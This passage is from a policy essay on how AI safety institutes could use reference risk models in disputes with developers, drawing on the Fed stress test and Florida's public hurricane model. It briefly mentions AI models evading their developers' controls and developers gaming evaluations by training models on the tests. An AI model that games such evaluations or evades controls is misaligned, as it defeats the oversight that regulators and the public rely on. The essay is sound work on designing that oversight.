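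The institute should also announce which figure applies while it waits. The developer gains nothing by opening its logs if its own $4.6 million estimate applies, but it has a good reason to open them if the institute's $23 million applies, because any credible evidence would lower that estimate. The NRC did something similar when it refused to rely on Entergy's most optimistic flood estimates. An institute that chose pessimistic values without justification would soon lose developers' cooperation, so it needs a reason for each cautious value, such as never having seen evidence that the monitoring works.

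The institute gets better evidence from running its own test than from reading documents, but the developer has to allow the test and keep it secret from its staff. If a company says a system is 80 percent effective but refuses a blind test, the refusal is informative, but the institute still doesn't know how effective the system is.

Attaching conditions takes legal power, which the EU's AI Office has and AISI doesn't. With a risk model, a regulator can work out the condition from the harm it will accept. In the earlier example, a government that tolerated $30 million a year from the fraud could accept $10 million of uplift. Monitoring would then have to catch a share *m* of the criminals who get past the filters, where

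$$46 \times 0.5 \times (1 - m) \leq 10, \quad \text{so} \quad m \geq 57\%.$$

The test result of 60 percent barely meets this, and its plausible range extends well below it. The regulator might allow the release if the developer raised the rate to 75 percent within three months and let the institute retest it. At 75 percent, the uplift would be about $5.8 million.

Publishing the difference is the strongest step a body without such powers can take. A short statement could say that the developer estimates $4.6 million and the institute $23 million, that the gap comes almost entirely from the monitoring, and that the company has declined a test. Insurers, business customers and journalists could then follow up. If the Cato Institute is right about the FTC, a company that had publicly promised 80 percent might also have to explain itself to the agency. The institute should publish its agreements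 with developers as well, because a record of disputes alone would mislead readers in the same way as Lochbaum's list of yellow and red findings.

A developer embarrassed by a published disagreement may stop cooperating, and nothing in Britain prevents that. A government that wants its institute to publish disagreements probably has to give the institute a right of access first.

A draft bill from Anthropic would add a much stronger power as the final step. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, says that evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and that developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to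 suspend the AI model.

The power would apply only to a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI model evading its developer's controls. The fraud would fall far short of the damage threshold even if the institute's $23 million estimate were five times too low. For harms that qualify, a judge would need to know the chance of a single disaster above the threshold. A reference risk model that reports only average yearly harm wouldn't provide that, so an institute would have to decide early whether its risk models should calculate the chance or the average. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

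### Should the risk model be public?

Two American public bodies that check companies with their own risk models have already had to answer this question. The US Federal Reserve, the central bank, runs a yearly stress test that estimates how much money each large bank would lose in a severe recession. The result helps determine how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) the bank must hold. The 2026 test covered 32 banks and assumed 10 percent unemployment and a 39 percent fall in commercial property prices. It projected more than $708 billion in loan losses, and every bank stayed above its minimum capital requirement (Federal Reserve, 2026).

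For years the Fed published the recession scenario but kept much of the detail of its calculations secret. Secrecy makes it harder for banks to exploit errors in the Fed's risk model. Suppose the model uses loss rates of 20 percent for one kind of loan and 10 percent for another, when the true rate for both is 15 percent. A bank that knows this can move $10 billion from the first kind to the second, which cuts its measured losses by $1 billion but leaves its real risk the same. If every bank does this, they all end up holding the loans whose losses the Fed has underestimated.

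The banks replied that they had to hold billions of dollars based on calculations they couldn't examine, and in December 2024 banking groups sued. The Federal Reserve has since moved a long way towards their position. In February 2026 it froze capital requirements until 2027 so that public comments could expose "any deficiencies in our supervisory models", as its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, put it. On 30 September it made the change permanent by a vote of six to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the risk models.

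Michael Barr, the member who opposed the decision, thinks the new rules significantly weaken the test. According to TNOnline's Brazilian report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, he fears the Fed will come to depend on a test that lacks credibility and no longer measures whether the largest banks have enough capital. The first test under the new rules takes place in 2027, so there is no evidence yet about who is right.

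From 2028, the same rules average each bank's last two results to make its capital requirement steadier. The Fed expects the rules to halve the typical year-to-year change. An AI institute shouldn't copy the averaging. If a new AI model raised the uplift from $23 million to $100 million, a two-year average would be $61.5 million in the year when the warning mattered most.

Florida's case is closer to the NRC's. After Hurricane Andrew ruined several insurers in 1992, the rest began to rely on private companies' computer simulations of storm damage and used the results to justify higher premiums. In 1995 the state set up an expert commission to review these simulations against published standards. It also paid a team led by Florida International University to build the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, which the state's insurance regulator uses to check the premiums that insurers propose.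 Insurers can pay to run their own policies through the model. The team publishes its methods and submits them to the same commission that reviews the private models.

State law also requires insurers to provide policy and claims data on request for the public version. British and American institutes have no such right to AI developers' logs.

Publishing a risk model is less dangerous in Florida than it would be for AI. Insurers can try to exploit a public hurricane model, for example by basing a rate request on whichever approved simulation suits them, but nobody can use information about which roofs fail at 150 miles an hour to cause or steer a hurricane. An account of which step stops most biological attacks would help people planning such an attack. Storms also come often enough in Florida for the team to compare its predictions with insurance claims.

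AI developers can also game the estimate more easily than banks can, because they can train an AI model on the tests used to produce it. The UK institute gave this reason for secrecy from the beginning. According to techUK (2024), a British industry body, the institute planned to keep detailed results and methods private "to prevent manipulation risks". But the institute can keep test questions secret without hiding the risk model. If developers know that the institute counts 250 criminals and six attempts a year, they can dispute those numbers, but they can't change them by training an AI model.

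Jackson and colleagues propose tiered access, with general findings open to everyone and detailed scenarios only for trusted technical bodies. They add that a risk model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its raw numbers, and less sensitive. For a reference risk model, the tiers might look like this.

| Part of the risk model | Main danger in publishing it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
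| Formula, definitions of harm, rules for updating | Little | Everyone |
| Fraud and ransomware baselines | Little, since criminals know their own business | Everyone |
| Experts' estimates of what a test score implies | Developers concentrate on the tests that count most | Everyone, after the institute has finished the assessment |
| Test questions and methods for beating safeguards | Gaming and misuse | The institute, and auditors under contract |
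| Detailed biological scenarios | Misuse | People with security clearance |
| One developer's safeguard failure rates | Misuse, and harm to the company | The developer and the institute, with a rounded range for everyone else |

Under these rules, almost all of the fraud dispute could be public. Anyone could see the $46 million, the two estimates of the safeguards and the reason for the gap, while the developer's logs stayed private. In a dispute about a pathogen, the public would see little more than two ranges and the general category of the disputed step, and perhaps less.

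The secret parts of the model most need independent review, because an error there could last for years without anyone outside noticing. Cleared specialists from another public body could re-run those parts each year, much as the NRC's outside reviewers examined two SPAR models in 2009, and publish how much the total risk estimate changed. None of them should have helped build the model, and because the field is so small, that may mean recruiting them from another country.
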